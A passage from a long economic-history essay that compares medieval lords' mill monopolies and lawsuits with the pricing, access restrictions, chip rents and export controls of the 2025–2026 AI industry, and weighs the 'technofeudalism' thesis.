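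Astra's standard list price is the same from the large cloud companies as from OpenAI. ModelIndex.ai's *GPT-6.2 Astra API Pricing & Speed* (2026) shows OpenAI, Amazon and Microsoft all charging $8 and $40, though Amazon and Microsoft charge 10% more for processing in the United States. Large customers may negotiate discounts that do not appear on price lists.

### The price of a finished task

Models differ in how many tokens they need to produce what a customer wants, such as a working program or a checked contract. FrontierCode 2.0 tests whether a model's changes to software are good enough for a real project to accept. Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, reports that Fable 5.2 cost an average of $6.72 per task on this test at its "High" effort setting. Claude Opus 5.5, at half the price per token, cost $12.82 per task at its highest setting and scored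 nearly the same. If the two models used the same mix of input and output, Opus needed almost four times as many tokens. At its highest setting, Fable cost $44.70 per task and scored lower than it did one setting down.

OpenAI's comparisons show an even wider gap. OpenAI says GPT-6.2 Astra outscored GPT-6 Astra on Agents' Last Exam, a test of multi-step professional work, at less than a third of the cost. The main token prices had fallen by only a fifth, so most of the saving must have come from using fewer tokens or more cached ones. OpenAI also put Astra's cost at 5% of Fable 5.2's, although the two have the same main prices. OpenAI chose that comparison, and Fable's results left out nine tasks.

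Willison tests each new model by asking it to draw a pelican riding a bicycle. At high effort, the drawing cost 18 cents with GPT-6 Astra and 12 cents with GPT-6.2 Astra. At maximum effort, the cost rose from 63 cents to 89. One drawing at each setting is a tiny sample, but it shows that a customer's bill can rise after a 20% price cut.

### Dearer chips

Renting the chips became more expensive while tokens became cheaper. In April 2026 SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reported that customers had already booked all the capacity due to open before August or September. (GPUs are the type of accelerator that Nvidia sells.) Six months earlier, most observers had expected rents to fall steeply as the chips aged.

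The Korean news report *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* (정, 2026) gives late-summer prices from Ornn, a trading platform for computing. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) gives the October price, and its *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) gives the November prices.

| Rent per chip per hour, 2026 | H100 (from 2022) | H200 | B200 | B300 |
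|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early August | $2.69 | | | |
| 7 September | $3.28 | $4.56 | $6.75 | |
| Mid-October | $2.74 | | | |
| 28 November | $2.95 | $6.88 | $9.52 | $10.85 |

The rows may not be fully comparable, because indexes measure rental prices differently. In mid-October the median advertised price of an H100 was $3.53, 29% above the actual transaction price. A change of index could therefore explain all of the H100's apparent fall in the autumn, but it is less likely to explain the B200's 41% rise in under three months or the H200's 51% rise.

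Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* reports that the median posted price for the newest group of chips rose from $2.12 in October 2024 to $5.45 in November 2026, while the median for the oldest group fell from $1.77 to $1.06. The chips on offer changed between those dates, so some of the increase reflects better chips rather than a higher price for the same chip.

The August rise in H100 rental prices was a windfall for the chips' owners. An extra 59 cents an hour would add about $5,200 a year to the income from a chip in constant use, without raising the owner's power bill. This extra income is economic rent, but it is hard to call it monopoly rent when the October survey of advertised prices covered 34 providers. Any monopoly is more likely to be further up the supply chain.

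Rising costs may also be part of the explanation. On 1 October, the cloud company Nebius raised its H100 price from $3.85 to $4.50 and its B300 price from $7.85 to $9.50. The Chinese technology site 钛媒体 reports in *GPU租赁最高涨21%，云计算服务提供商Nebius盘前涨超9%* that Nebius also raised the price of memory on servers without accelerators by 41%. Nvidia does not control that market, so the shortage went well beyond Nvidia's chips.

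Nvidia has reportedly told large customers to expect price increases of more than 15% on servers shipping in early 2027. *Blackwell & Vera Rubin GPU Price Increase 2027* (Narahari, 2026) cites press reports that attribute the increases to memory costs. If the servers earn Nvidia's average gross margin of about 75%, a $100 sale has $25 of direct costs. A $15 increase would cover a 60% rise in those costs, of which memory is only one. Unless memory has become far more expensive, Nvidia will also make more profit on each server.

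### Limits, queues and substitutes

A monthly subscription resembles a customary toll in that the price can stay the same while the customer gets less for it. When Anthropic cut the price of cached input in September, only customers who paid by the token benefited. *Two Meters*, a developer's blog post (paddo, 2026), reports that subscribers on Anthropic's Max plan were meanwhile complaining on Reddit that they used up a five-hour allowance in 15 to 20 minutes. Anthropic announced the price cut, but the 15 to 20 minutes is the users' own claim. Even if it is accurate, the cause could be a model that uses more tokens per request rather than a tighter limit.

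Unlike mill customers, who waited their turn, API customers can pay to wait less. TrustList's *GPT-6.2 Astra* (2026) lists OpenAI's prices by speed. Work that can wait in a batch costs half the standard price, and fast service costs double. "Ultrafast" service costs three times the standard price until the end of February 2027, and six times from March. From then, a million output tokens will cost between $20 and $240, depending on the speed.

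Some of that difference reflects a real cost, since a machine that handles fewer requests at once produces fewer tokens an hour. But the cost of ultrafast service is very unlikely to double overnight on 1 March, when its price does, so at least one of the two prices must be some way from cost. Selling speed also gives a provider a reason to keep its standard service slow, although there is no evidence that OpenAI has done so. Long requests also carry a surcharge. Once the input passes 272,000 tokens, the input price doubles for the entire request, so a thousand extra tokens can raise the input charge from $2.18 to $4.37.

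Customers can also receive a weaker model than the one they chose. *Claude Fable 5.2*, Anthropic's product page, states that many queries about cybersecurity and biology go to less capable models if safeguards flag them. In most Claude applications, flagged cybersecurity queries go to Opus 4.8 and flagged biology queries to Opus 5, both older than the current Opus. This resembles a miller returning coarser meal than he had promised, except that Anthropic discloses the substitution and gives as its reason that people could use Fable to build weapons or attack computer systems. Researchers with legitimate work can apply for looser safeguards.

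Customers can also lose access to a model altogether. Anthropic apologised to customers for an interruption to Fable 5 before restoring it. TrustList's *Claude Fable 5.2* (2026) reports that the company will not retire the newer model before 9 November 2027, which guarantees customers one year of access. After that, they may have to test their software on a replacement and pay whatever it costs at the time.

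All of these terms are public. Secretly worsening the service would be closer to Derry's hole in the malt mill, but that remains an allegation, as in the complaints about Opus 4.6 earlier in 2026.

### How prices can fall while rent grows

A falling price shows that customers are better off, but it does not show that the seller's margin is shrinking. Suppose a lab rents accelerators by the hour and improves its software so that each one produces four times as many tokens:

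| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Rent for one accelerator, per hour | $3.00 | $4.00 |
| Tokens it produces in an hour | 1 million | 4 million |
| Running cost per million tokens | $3.00 | $1.00 |
| Price per million tokens | $5.00 | $2.50 |
| Left after running costs | $2.00 | $1.50 |
| Share of the price left | 40% | 60% |

Customers pay half as much, the accelerator's owner charges a third more, and the lab keeps a larger share of each sale. If customers respond by buying twice as many tokens, the lab also keeps more money in total. Whether any of that money is economic rent depends on how much the lab spent on training and how soon it has to pay for training again.

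Du attributes slightly more than all of the price decline to better software and model design, with hardware making almost no difference. But that figure is a residual, which is what remains after subtracting the measured causes. Du's data cover prices and training costs but not what providers spend on running their models, so the residual could also include shrinking profit margins.

Du also argues that early reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, were expensive because of market power. OpenAI's o1 cost $15 per million input tokens. DeepSeek released R1 in early 2025 at 55 cents, and Du reasons that nobody could have sold it so cheaply if reasoning were inherently expensive. R1's price is good evidence that o1's price could not last, but weaker evidence about OpenAI's costs, because DeepSeek may have had a more efficient model or accepted a loss to win customers.

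Du's average premium for reasoning models, 31.5 times the price of other models, is also too high to take literally. It averages four quarterly figures, the first of which compares o1-preview at $15 with other models averaging 18 cents. Yet o1-preview cost only three times GPT-4o's launch price of $5 a few months earlier.

Training costs explain some of the differences in price, but it is unclear how much. Across 18 models, Du finds that a 10% higher training cost is associated with a price about 4% higher. When Du allows for differences between vendors, using the 12 models with enough data, the figure drops to about 1%.

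To estimate the rent in a token's price, an outsider would need to know the lab's training costs, how many accelerator-hours the model uses per million tokens, what the lab pays for those hours, and what customers pay after discounts. Open-weight models can partly substitute for this information, because many companies can host the same model and competition should push its price towards the running cost. A closed model of similar size that sold for much more would then be earning a margin over running costs, but outsiders can make this comparison only if they know the closed model's size.

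Changes in cost also provide evidence about margins. Rental prices for the newer chips rose sharply between September and November 2026, while Anthropic and OpenAI cut their top prices by a fifth. The companies' long-term contracts would have protected them from some of the increase. Beyond that, either their models had become cheaper to run or they had margin to give up. Figures for tokens per accelerator-hour before and after the cuts would show which.

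## How owners kept users from going elsewhere

When customers went to a cheaper supplier, a mill lord could take them to court, and sometimes he could shut the other supplier down. An AI company cannot fine customers for buying from a competitor, but it can refuse to serve people. It mostly refuses competitors, suspected abusers and people in certain countries.

### Fines and seizures

A lord's cheapest first step against tenants who used other mills was to fine them in his manor court. At Walsham le Willows in Suffolk, the lord owned both windmills. *Walsham's Two Medieval Windmills*, a local history, reports that the court charged thirteen people with milling their corn elsewhere between 1316 and 1398. It fined them 2d, 3d or 6d each, when a day's pay averaged 3d. It fined Robert Hawes 12d in 1393 for using a mill at Ashfield, but he held about 40 acres, and the court set fines partly by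 what people could afford.

The lord made very little from these fines. If all thirteen had paid 6d each, their fines and Hawes's 12d would have come to 7s 6d over 82 years. In the late 1420s, one of the mills brought in 33s 4d a year in rent. The fines may not have deterred many people either. Archaeologists walking the fields found broken hand mills on many of the village's medieval sites, and people ate much of their grain as pottage, which needed only rough crushing.

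A small fine could cost a household less than the toll. Suppose a household ground 40 bushels a year, worth 6d a bushel. A toll of a sixteenth would take grain worth 15d. If the household used a hand mill instead and was fined 3d a year, it would be 12d better off, apart from the labour of grinding. The Mills Archive notes that some tenants chose to pay a fine so that they could use another mill or their own.

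Seizing a miller's equipment hurt him more than a fine did. The Abbey of St Albans had been confiscating hand mills since the thirteenth century, and when John Chertsey set up a horse mill at Watford in 1455, the abbot's bailiff soon took the stones. The Walsham accounts give some idea of the loss. A new stone for the windmill there cost 46s 8d in 1446–7, or 140 days' pay for a carpenter, who could earn 4d a day. Chertsey's stones may have been smaller and cheaper.

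A powerful lord might also have a whole mill destroyed. In 1191 Abbot Samson of Bury St Edmunds ordered the destruction of a windmill that Herbert the dean had built on church land without the abbot's permission.

### Suing in the Exchequer

By the late sixteenth century, lords were increasingly taking milling disputes to the Court of Exchequer. The plaintiff filed a bill, the defendant answered it, witnesses gave statements, and the judges issued a decree. Most cases ended well before a decree. Braddick and Winter found 1,231 mill cases between 1558 and 1815, of which 556 reached the witness stage. Up to 1688, the period for which they could also count cases that ended earlier, 675 out of 1,127 never reached that stage. Plaintiffs commonly opened a case to push the other side into a cheaper settlement.

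Just under 60% of these 556 cases, roughly 330, concerned suit of mill. Winter applies the same share to the whole collection of more than 1,200 cases, which may also be right.

Lords went to this court even over small equipment. Of the cases that involved a hand mill, 98.3% were about suit of mill. In 1578 the owner of the customary mills at Mansfield accused the proprietors of Memotts Mill, a cloth mill they had converted to grind grain, of diverting his watercourse as well as taking his customers. Braddick and Winter estimate that 15 to 20% of suit-of-mill cases included a complaint about water.

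Courts did not always uphold a mill's monopoly. Victoria County History's *The ancient borough* (1958) describes a dispute at Leicester, where John Chippingdale held the Castle Mills in 1593. He agreed to let an arbitrator decide whether the townspeople had to use the mills, but neglected to arrange the arbitration and kept suing people who ground their corn elsewhere. A later leaseholder, Sir Edward Hastings, sued Wyatt Fowler in 1605. Hastings also wanted to require his special permission for other mills, including one the town owned. The case seems to have ended with a ruling that people had to use the Castle Mills only when it was convenient for them.

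The town then bought the mills from the Duchy of Lancaster, paying £600 by 1638, and sold them in 1685 for £130. By then the malt mill had gone and the buyer had to take on a fixed yearly rent, so a weaker hold on customers can explain only part of the fall in price. One of the town's tenants complained that his rent was high only because the town had paid too much for the mills.

### The fight over Pullabrook

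The lords of Bovey Tracey kept winning in court but took almost a century to get rid of their main rival. John Skirdon, a substantial tenant of the manor, built mills at Pullabrook in the late 1590s. In 1599 the Exchequer decreed that every inhabitant must use Bovey Mills, which belonged to the Southcott family.

In 1601 a group of inhabitants asked the court to overturn the decree. They had discussed it in alehouses and at Newton Abbot market, and had set up a common fund to pay for the case. About sixty of them went to the high sheriff of Devon to complain. Their spokesman, John Wills, told him that they were "free borne but made bond slaves" by the decree. The lord treasurer called their petition factious and upheld the decree.

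Thomas Southcott and Skirdon also fought in the Star Chamber, where each accused the other's side of perjury or slander. Skirdon spent eight weeks in the Fleet prison for supposedly slandering court officials, and had to pay a fine and £6 13s 4d in costs. In 1608 Southcott sued again, this time to have Pullabrook demolished.

Southcott never finished the case. Skirdon owed his creditors £300, so Southcott could not expect to recover his costs even if he won. Skirdon also had a wife and ten children, and Southcott wrote to his attorney that people who pitied the man would condemn him for continuing the case. Southcott sold the manor and the mills to Nicholas Everleigh.

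Southcott put his legal costs at £500 and believed that Skirdon had spent about as much. If so, Skirdon had spent seven and a half times what Pullabrook had cost him to build. Southcott's spending is also hard to justify, because the highest estimate of the toll that Bovey Mills would lose to their rivals was £13 6s 8d a year, and at that rate he would have needed more than 37 years to recover £500. He may have exaggerated the cost or expected a quicker victory. But the decree also discouraged other people from leaving, and it remained useful to later lords.

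Owners still had to enforce the decree, though. After the sale, people in the town said that it was "of noe force". Everleigh had it announced in the parish church and then went to court for another, which he got in 1615. In the 1660s the miller complained about a lack of customers, so Sir John Stawell, by then the lord, started a suit against 40 or 50 inhabitants, but he let it drop.

His son William was more persistent. By the late 1680s William Southmead had rebuilt Pullabrook, and Stawell went back to the Exchequer. In 1691 he won a decree that covered the rival's staff as well as the customers. It banned other mills' loaders from entering the manor, the borough or the parish. Loaders were servants who fetched grain from people's houses and brought back the meal. Some witnesses had named this service as a main reason for leaving Bovey Mills, which did not offer it to them.

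Southmead's legal costs and falling income left him short of money, and he sold Pullabrook to Stawell in the 1690s. Stawell demolished the mills and put a clause in the estate's lease forbidding the tenant to rebuild them. His earlier lawsuit against Southmead had presumably lowered the price. The purchase also spared him from having to enforce the decree against one household after another.

Stawell's successors relied more on warnings. The town crier announced that people who did not use Bovey Mills would be sued. In the 1720s Christopher Bale sent representatives to the house of a resident, Thomas Stanbury, to read him the decrees and persuade him that they were valid. Threats like these worked on some, but wealthier people could afford to ignore them.

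### When an AI company refuses service

AI companies impose their rules by contract. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all forbid customers from using their models to develop competing ones, for instance by distillation. This is a little like a ban on hand mills, because it stops customers from using the service to make their own substitute. But it binds only people who have accepted the terms, and those customers can still buy a competitor's model without breaking it.

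A provider can enforce its terms by closing an account, which is much faster than suing in the Exchequer, as mill owners did. The harm to the user depends on how hard it is to switch providers. Someone who uses a chatbot for letters can move to another in minutes, but a company that has built a product on one model needs longer, and its own customers have to wait.

People whose accounts are closed can try to open new ones, so providers have added identity checks. In April 2025 OpenAI introduced a check that requires organisations to submit a government-issued identity document before using some of its more advanced models through the API. Providers also exclude whole countries. OpenAI began blocking API traffic from China in July 2024. In September 2025 Anthropic extended its own exclusion to companies anywhere that are majority-owned by firms based in unsupported regions, such as China.

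Regional exclusions turn away people who want to pay, so they are a poor way to collect rent. A lord who refused to grind for half the parish would have lost half his toll. The company may still gain by keeping its models from competitors or avoiding trouble with its own government, and it may believe its models would be dangerous in the wrong hands.

A case from June 2025 looks more like the treatment of Pullabrook. Windsurf made software for writing code, and many of its customers used it with Anthropic's Claude models. After reports that OpenAI was going to buy Windsurf, Anthropic cut off most of Windsurf's direct access to Claude with less than a week's notice. Jared Kaplan, one of Anthropic's founders, said that it would be odd to sell Claude to OpenAI and that Anthropic was short of computing capacity. OpenAI's purchase then fell through, Cognition bought Windsurf in July, and Claude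 returned to the product. The timing suggests that the owner's identity mattered more than the shortage.

Anthropic had its own coding product, Claude Code, so it could hope to win some of the customers that Windsurf lost. The cut-off did less damage than it would have if Windsurf had relied on a single supplier, because Windsurf could still offer models from other labs and its customers could connect their own Anthropic accounts. But a small company that resells access to someone else's model has little protection against losing that access if a larger competitor tries to buy the company.

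In August 2025 Anthropic cut off OpenAI's own access to Claude. It said OpenAI's engineers had broken its terms by using Claude Code while preparing GPT-5. OpenAI replied that testing other companies' models was normal industry practice, and Anthropic said it would still allow access for safety tests and comparisons. OpenAI had its own models to fall back on, so it lost much less than Windsurf had.

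### Holding back the strongest models

A lab can also keep its best model from nearly everybody. OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2 for nine months in 2019 because it was worried about misuse. It did not yet sell access to its models, so it could gain few sales from the delay. The motive is harder to judge when a lab has customers and competitors, as Anthropic did when it restricted Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026.

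The safety argument for limiting access is that the model was unusually good at finding flaws in software, an ability attackers could use as easily as defenders. A general release could not have been undone. Anthropic therefore started with organisations that maintain widely used software, which gave them time to repair flaws before others had a comparable tool.

The commercial explanation for a restricted release is that it is profitable for the lab. The chosen partners get a head start over their own competitors, which gives them a reason to stay on good terms with the lab. Rival labs cannot use the model, so they cannot train on its outputs. The lab can still use the model in its own research, and if it is short of accelerators, it avoids disappointing customers it could not have served.

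A company's later conduct is better evidence of its reasons for limiting access than its announcement is. If danger is the reason, the limits should fall on dangerous uses and ease as safeguards improve. Anthropic began selling Claude Fable 5 generally two months after the announcement and reroutes only flagged cybersecurity and biology requests, which roughly fits the safety explanation. But a two-month lead is worth a good deal in this market, and a shortage of computing power could have caused the same delay. The comparison with mills doesn't help here, because lords had no need to guard against misuse of flour.

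### Export controls

Governments can forbid sales that the owner would like to make. Since October 2022 the United States has required licences to export advanced AI chips, and the equipment for making them, to China. The stated purpose is to keep them from China's armed forces. The Dutch government has never let ASML ship its most advanced lithography machines to China. China, in turn, requires licences for exports of its gallium.

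Suit of mill brought the lord income, whereas export controls cost the seller money. Nvidia designed weaker chips that fell within the American limits, but in April 2025 the American government began requiring an export licence for one of them, the H20. Nvidia took a charge of $4.5 billion for stock and commitments it could no longer use. The controls also shelter Chinese chip designers from Nvidia's competition, so Nvidia may face stronger rivals later.

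American labs may benefit from export controls on chips, because their Chinese competitors have less computing power as a result. Anthropic has publicly argued for strict controls. That position is consistent with both its stated fears about authoritarian governments and an interest in keeping competitors short of chips.

In August 2025 Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the American government 15% of their revenue from certain chips sold to China, in return for licences to make sales it had prohibited. In December President Trump said that Nvidia could sell the more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers if the government received 25%. These payments are closer to a lord's toll than anything an AI company charges, since they are the price of permission from an authority that can forbid the sale, but the government collected them and Nvidia had to pay. The rates were also much higher than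 at Bovey Tracey, where the miller took a sixteenth.

### Does "technofeudalism" fit?

Some writers think large technology companies have come to resemble feudal lords. The best known is Yanis Varoufakis, an economist and former Greek finance minister. In ZNetwork's *The Marxist Case for the Technofeudal Hypothesis*, he describes what he calls cloud capital, networked machines that shape people's behaviour instead of producing goods for sale. His example is Amazon's voice assistant, Alexa, which learns what its users like until they trust its recommendations. When they buy a product it recommends, Amazon keeps up to 40% of the price.

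Varoufakis calls this commission cloud rent. He models it on absolute ground rent, the payment a landowner can demand just for permission to use land. Some of the 40% presumably covers Amazon's costs, so it cannot all be economic rent in the ordinary sense. Varoufakis acknowledges that profits and rents have always been hard to separate in company accounts.

Varoufakis, the leading advocate of technofeudalism, does not apply the theory to the sale of computing and model access. He treats Amazon, when it rents out servers, and OpenAI and Anthropic, when they sell subscriptions, as ordinary capitalist firms selling a commodity. In *Can we escape AI slavery?*, Varoufakis (2026) compares a ChatGPT subscription to a newspaper subscription or a car lease.

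He does not expect that business to last. He thinks DeepSeek's cheap model showed in January 2025 that any start-up could wipe out the profits from selling AI, and that firms will have to turn to cloud rent or fail. He also argues that the costs of large models grow exponentially while subscription revenue grows roughly linearly. The figures for 2026 so far do not seem to fit that pattern. Anthropic's revenue more than tripled between the first quarter and the third, and its operating loss in the third was only 3% of revenue.

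Varoufakis's prediction about personal assistants is more plausible. An assistant that remembers years of a user's conversations, habits and disappointments could be very hard to give up, and he compares leaving it to a divorce. This switching cost would perhaps be very large, but it would be much smaller if users could take their history with them.

Varoufakis also compares the few companies that own AI infrastructure to a city's water company, because nobody lays several sets of pipes under the same street. The comparison overstates how tied a lab is to one supplier. Anthropic buys computing from four large suppliers, although its choice of chips is narrower.

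One critic, Henry Snow, objects that users are not serfs because they can and often do leave platforms. Varoufakis replies that this freedom is only formal. People can delete an application, but every review, purchase and post they contribute makes leaving harder. He points out that Marx made a similar argument about workers, who were free to refuse a job but needed wages to live.

He is right that a legal freedom can be expensive to use. But the people of Bovey Tracey spent years fighting for that freedom because it was worth money to them. The mills offered much the same service, so once no court prevented it, a customer could change mills by walking to another one. If every costly choice counts as serfdom, the word no longer distinguishes a household under a court decree from a company that would have to rewrite its software.

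Varoufakis has a mathematical model too, which follows the profit rate in ordinary production, π, and the rate of return from cloud rent, ρ:

change in π over time = α × (ρ − ρ\*)

change in ρ over time = β × (π\* − π)

Here π\* and ρ\* are thresholds, and α and β set the speed of adjustment. If the thresholds stay fixed, the two rates cycle around them forever, much like predator and prey populations. Varoufakis predicts that both rates will eventually collapse because he expects the thresholds to fall as cloud capital grows and employs fewer people. The model assumes that cloud rent exists, so it cannot be used to decide whether a particular payment is cloud rent.

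The French economist Cédric Durand defends the feudal comparison on somewhat different grounds. In *Scouting capital's frontiers* (2022), he argues that large platforms control how people and businesses coordinate with each other. The more users a platform has, the better it works, and smaller firms can hardly catch up. He therefore thinks a platform's income is closer to a road toll or a lord's levy than to payment in a market.

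Durand uses the historian Guy Bois's definition of feudalism, which combines small producers working individually with a levy that the lord collects through political constraint. Durand accepts that the first part does not describe a modern economy, in which everyone depends on the work of many others, so his case has to rest on the second.

That part of Durand's case is weak, because the forces he describes (size, data and the cost of entry) are not political. He concedes that platforms can lose their position, as MySpace did to Facebook. A lord with a decree was protected against that. Durand does mention monopolies that governments guarantee, and patents and copyright are examples, but a patent only stops other people from copying an invention and does not oblige anybody to buy it.

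Durand's evidence is that investment has declined as a share of output in rich countries since the 1970s, while profits have become more concentrated. In the United States, firms at the 90th percentile earned 2.1 times the median profit in the 1970s and more than six times the median by 2017. These figures are compatible with monopoly rent but do not show its source. Durand says that a return to feudalism would require a general retreat from production. He wrote that before the boom in data centres, which is evidence against such a retreat. Durand calls the answer uncertain.

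He was replying to Evgeny Morozov, a writer on technology, who sees no need for the feudal label. According to Durand, Morozov argues that capitalism has always relied partly on force, so the presence of some force in the digital economy does not make it a new system. Morozov also asks why companies that supposedly live off idle rents spend tens of billions on research. In a passage that ZNetwork quotes, he adds that Google can count as a regular capitalist firm if we accept that it produces search results.

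Morozov's point about research is a good argument that technology companies are not idle, but a weaker one that they earn no monopoly rent, because an owner can invest and also restrict where customers go. The lord of Bovey Tracey invested in a third mill and still went to court to secure captive customers.

*Technofeudalism Is Just Capitalism*, published in the socialist journal Catalyst in 2025, says the word "technofeudalism" suggests lords who control serfs through direct coercion and ownership of something very scarce, but that Varoufakis and Durand offer tamer versions. It also summarizes their account of how the companies grew, in which central banks created money and cut interest rates after the crisis of 2007–8 and much of the money reached technology firms. This may explain how those firms paid for their expansion, but not why users would be unable to leave.

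*Same As It Ever Was*, in New Left Review, draws the most useful distinction for this dispute. Under feudalism one person compelled another directly, whereas under capitalism the compulsion is mostly impersonal and works through the market, although older kinds of force persist. The table applies that distinction to mills and AI.

| Who pays | What happens if they go elsewhere | What holds them |
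|---|---|---|
| A Bovey Tracey household after 1599 | The lord can sue them | A court decree |
| A company using a model through an API | It rewrites and tests software, and may get worse results | Dependence in a market |
| A lab with a long cloud contract | It still owes the minimum payments | A contract it agreed to |
| A lab buying accelerators | It finds few comparable chips and may have to wait | Dependence and scarcity |
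| Nvidia, selling licensed chips to China | It loses the Chinese sales | A government's power to forbid exports |

Of the payers in the table, a public authority compels only the household and Nvidia to pay, and Nvidia is the seller. The others pay because the alternatives are worse or because they signed a contract. "Technofeudalism" is therefore a misleading name for selling computing and model access, and "monopoly" or "dependence" would be more accurate where the evidence supports those terms.

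That does not mean the rents are small, since no law obliges anyone to buy the chips that earn Nvidia its profits.

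## Hand mills, rival mills and open-weight models

A hand mill let a household avoid the lord's toll without leaving home. In St Albans, a market town north of London that belonged to a rich abbey, people fought the abbey over hand mills for more than a century. Much of the story comes from the abbey's chronicle and from Thomas Walsingham, a monk there who had no sympathy for the rebels.

### St Albans, 1274 to 1381

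The Mills Archive records that St Albans Abbey confiscated four hand mills at a single sitting of its court in the thirteenth century. Victoria County History's *The city of St Albans* (1908) dates the first general resistance to 1274, when the townspeople refused to grind their corn or finish their cloth at the abbot's mills. They appealed to Queen Eleanor, who was visiting the abbey, but the king's justices ruled against them in 1275. Bennett and Elton, in *History of Corn Milling*, add that the abbot made his miller swear to be honest and let a jury of twelve investigate complaints. Their account needs some care because they place the abbey in Cirencester.

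The townspeople tried again in 1313–14, insisting on hand mills in their own houses, and lost again. They had a better chance in 1326, as Edward II was losing his throne. In *The Abbey at St Albans and its Relationship with its Lordship*, Toepfer (2017) lists seven demands they made, including hand mills and two seats in Parliament. When the abbot stalled, the townspeople besieged the abbey for ten days, but the monks had plenty of food.

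Early in 1327, under pressure from the Crown, the abbot agreed that St Albans was a borough. According to the Victoria County History, the agreement left open whether the townspeople had to use the abbot's mill, while Toepfer thinks they still did. Either way, the townspeople set up eighty hand mills.

The next abbot, Richard of Wallingford, saved money and waited. In 1331 his marshal went to summon a townsman accused of adultery, and both men died in the violence that followed. Royal judges came to investigate, and the abbot entertained them at the abbey's priory in Hertford. They convicted the townspeople of conspiracy. The abbot then prosecuted those who had stayed away from his mills. By 1332 the town had given up its charter, seal and common chest, and its millstones, which the abbot used to pave his parlour.

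One term of the surrender let the townspeople grind their own barley for £48 a year. The sum is surprisingly large, nearly 29 times the rent of one of Walsham's windmills in the late 1420s. St Albans was much bigger than Walsham and its brewers presumably needed a lot of malt, but the figure may be wrong. If it is right, the abbot had found a way to make money from home grinding instead of stopping it.

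The stones stayed in the parlour floor for about fifty years. CDAMM's *William Grindecobbe and the St Albans Uprising (1381)*, an entry in an online dictionary of religious movements, describes their removal during the Peasants' Revolt. On 14 June 1381, Grindecobbe led a group to London to seek support from the king and from the rebel leader Wat Tyler. The next day, rebels pulled up the stones and smashed them. Walsingham wrote that they shared out the pieces like blessed bread in church. On 16 June, although news of Tyler's death had arrived, the abbot allowed people to use hand mills.

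It did not last long. A knight arrived with the king's authority on 29 June and arrested Grindecobbe, and the royal judge later had him and fourteen others hanged. Toepfer dates the verdict to 13 October, but July seems more likely. CDAMM dates the order to fetch Grindecobbe from prison to 13 July, and on the same visit the judge dealt with the preacher John Ball, who died on 15 July.

Even then people kept using hand mills, and abbots were still trying to suppress them in the fifteenth century. When the abbot's constable seized the stones of John Chertsey's horse mill, Chertsey's wife and her neighbours attacked him and took the stones home, according to Bennett and Elton. The abbot went to court. Chertsey knelt before him and begged to be allowed to grind only oats, but the abbot refused.

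The abbots won whenever royal judges decided the matter, but people kept going back to hand mills, which suggests that many thought them worth the risk. It is harder to tell how much they resented the toll itself, because the rebels also wanted fishing, hunting, pasture and a borough of their own.

### What it cost to grind at home

Hand mills were cheap to own but tiring to use. Banyard describes women working at them for hours every day. A watermill ground the grain while the customer did something else, so a household that ground at home saved the toll but had to do the work itself.

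Winter gives one case where that labour can be priced. In the 1720s John Force of Bovey Tracey let people use his malt mill for 4d a bag, or 2d if they did the grinding themselves, so half the full price was for the work. If a bag held two bushels of malt worth 3 shillings a bushel, a toll of a sixteenth would have been worth 4½d. Force's full service would then have been only slightly cheaper than the lord's mill, and people would have saved much more by doing their own grinding.

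Malt suited a hand mill because brewers only need it cracked, whereas fine bread flour takes much longer to grind. Force said that 100 bags had earned him 33 shillings. His business was small compared with mills worth £110 a year, but it still led to a lawsuit.

Horse mills were more powerful than hand mills. They became more common after the Black Death because they cost less to build and maintain than watermills or windmills, although owners had to feed the horse. Owners could also grind grain for their neighbours, which worried lords more than hand mills did.

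Some lords banned hand mills outright. In about 1150 Cecilia de Rumelia gave the mill at Silsden in Yorkshire to a priory and forbade the townspeople to have their own. Anyone she caught using another mill would lose the grain to the priory and the horse to her. A Scottish law of 1283 was less strict and allowed people to grind wheat and rye by hand in a storm or where there were too few mills.

Other mill owners tolerated hand mills as long as nobody used them to compete. In 1243 John of the Mills sued Martin of Feltham and his wife, Agnes of Staines, for the toll he lost because they ground at home. Banyard reports that the couple won and kept their mill, on condition that they did not grind other people's grain. Meta put a similar condition on its Llama models. Most people could use them free of charge, but a company with more than 700 million monthly users needed Meta's permission.

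### Rival millers and an unhelpful jury

At Bovey Tracey, it was often easier to use another lord's mill than to grind at home. Rival millers made it easier for bakers to leave their own lord's mill by collecting grain and lending them money, but a loan could also tie a baker to his new miller. One baker who owed such favours to James Eastchurch of Chudleigh Mills said he could "not forsake him". Cloud companies do something similar when they give start-ups free computing. A start-up that builds its product with it may find it expensive to leave once it has to pay.

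The inhabitants had a common fund in 1601 because most customers could not afford to fight a lawsuit alone. If sixty people had split a bill of £500, which is what each side supposedly spent in the Pullabrook dispute, each would have owed more than £8. A baker who saved £2 a year on toll would have needed about four years to recover that, and an ordinary household far longer. Sharing the cost therefore made a lawsuit possible, but it was still not a good investment for most of them.

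A cheaper method was to deny that the duty existed. Early in the 1700s the lord, Christopher Bale senior, asked the borough court to try people who ground elsewhere, but its jury of local men refused. Winter quotes their answer, "we know noe such custome", from the court book for 17 October 1706. At least one juror, Bartholomew Prowse, must have known of the custom, since he had testified in the dispute that led to the decree of 1691.

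The jurors could not cancel that decree, but they could deny the lord a cheap local court and leave him with the expensive one in London. Their answer also challenged his right at its weak point, its reliance on local memory of the custom. When his son sued in 1722, the defendants again denied the custom and said their agent had looked for the decrees and found none.

### How far behind are open models?

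An open-weight model is like a hand mill in that people can process their own material on a machine they control. It is also usually somewhat worse than the best service they could pay for. Grogan (2026), in *The End of the Foundation Model Era*, writes that Meta's Llama 3 models matched GPT-4 for most practical purposes. The largest of them came out in July 2024, sixteen months after GPT-4. DeepSeek's R1 followed OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1-preview, after only four months. By DeepSeek's own figures, R1 was about level with the full version of o1, which OpenAI had released in the meantime:

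| Test | What it covers | DeepSeek R1 | OpenAI o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | Competition mathematics | 79.8% | 79.2% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Repairs to real software | 49.2% | 48.9% |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science | 71.5% | 75.7% |

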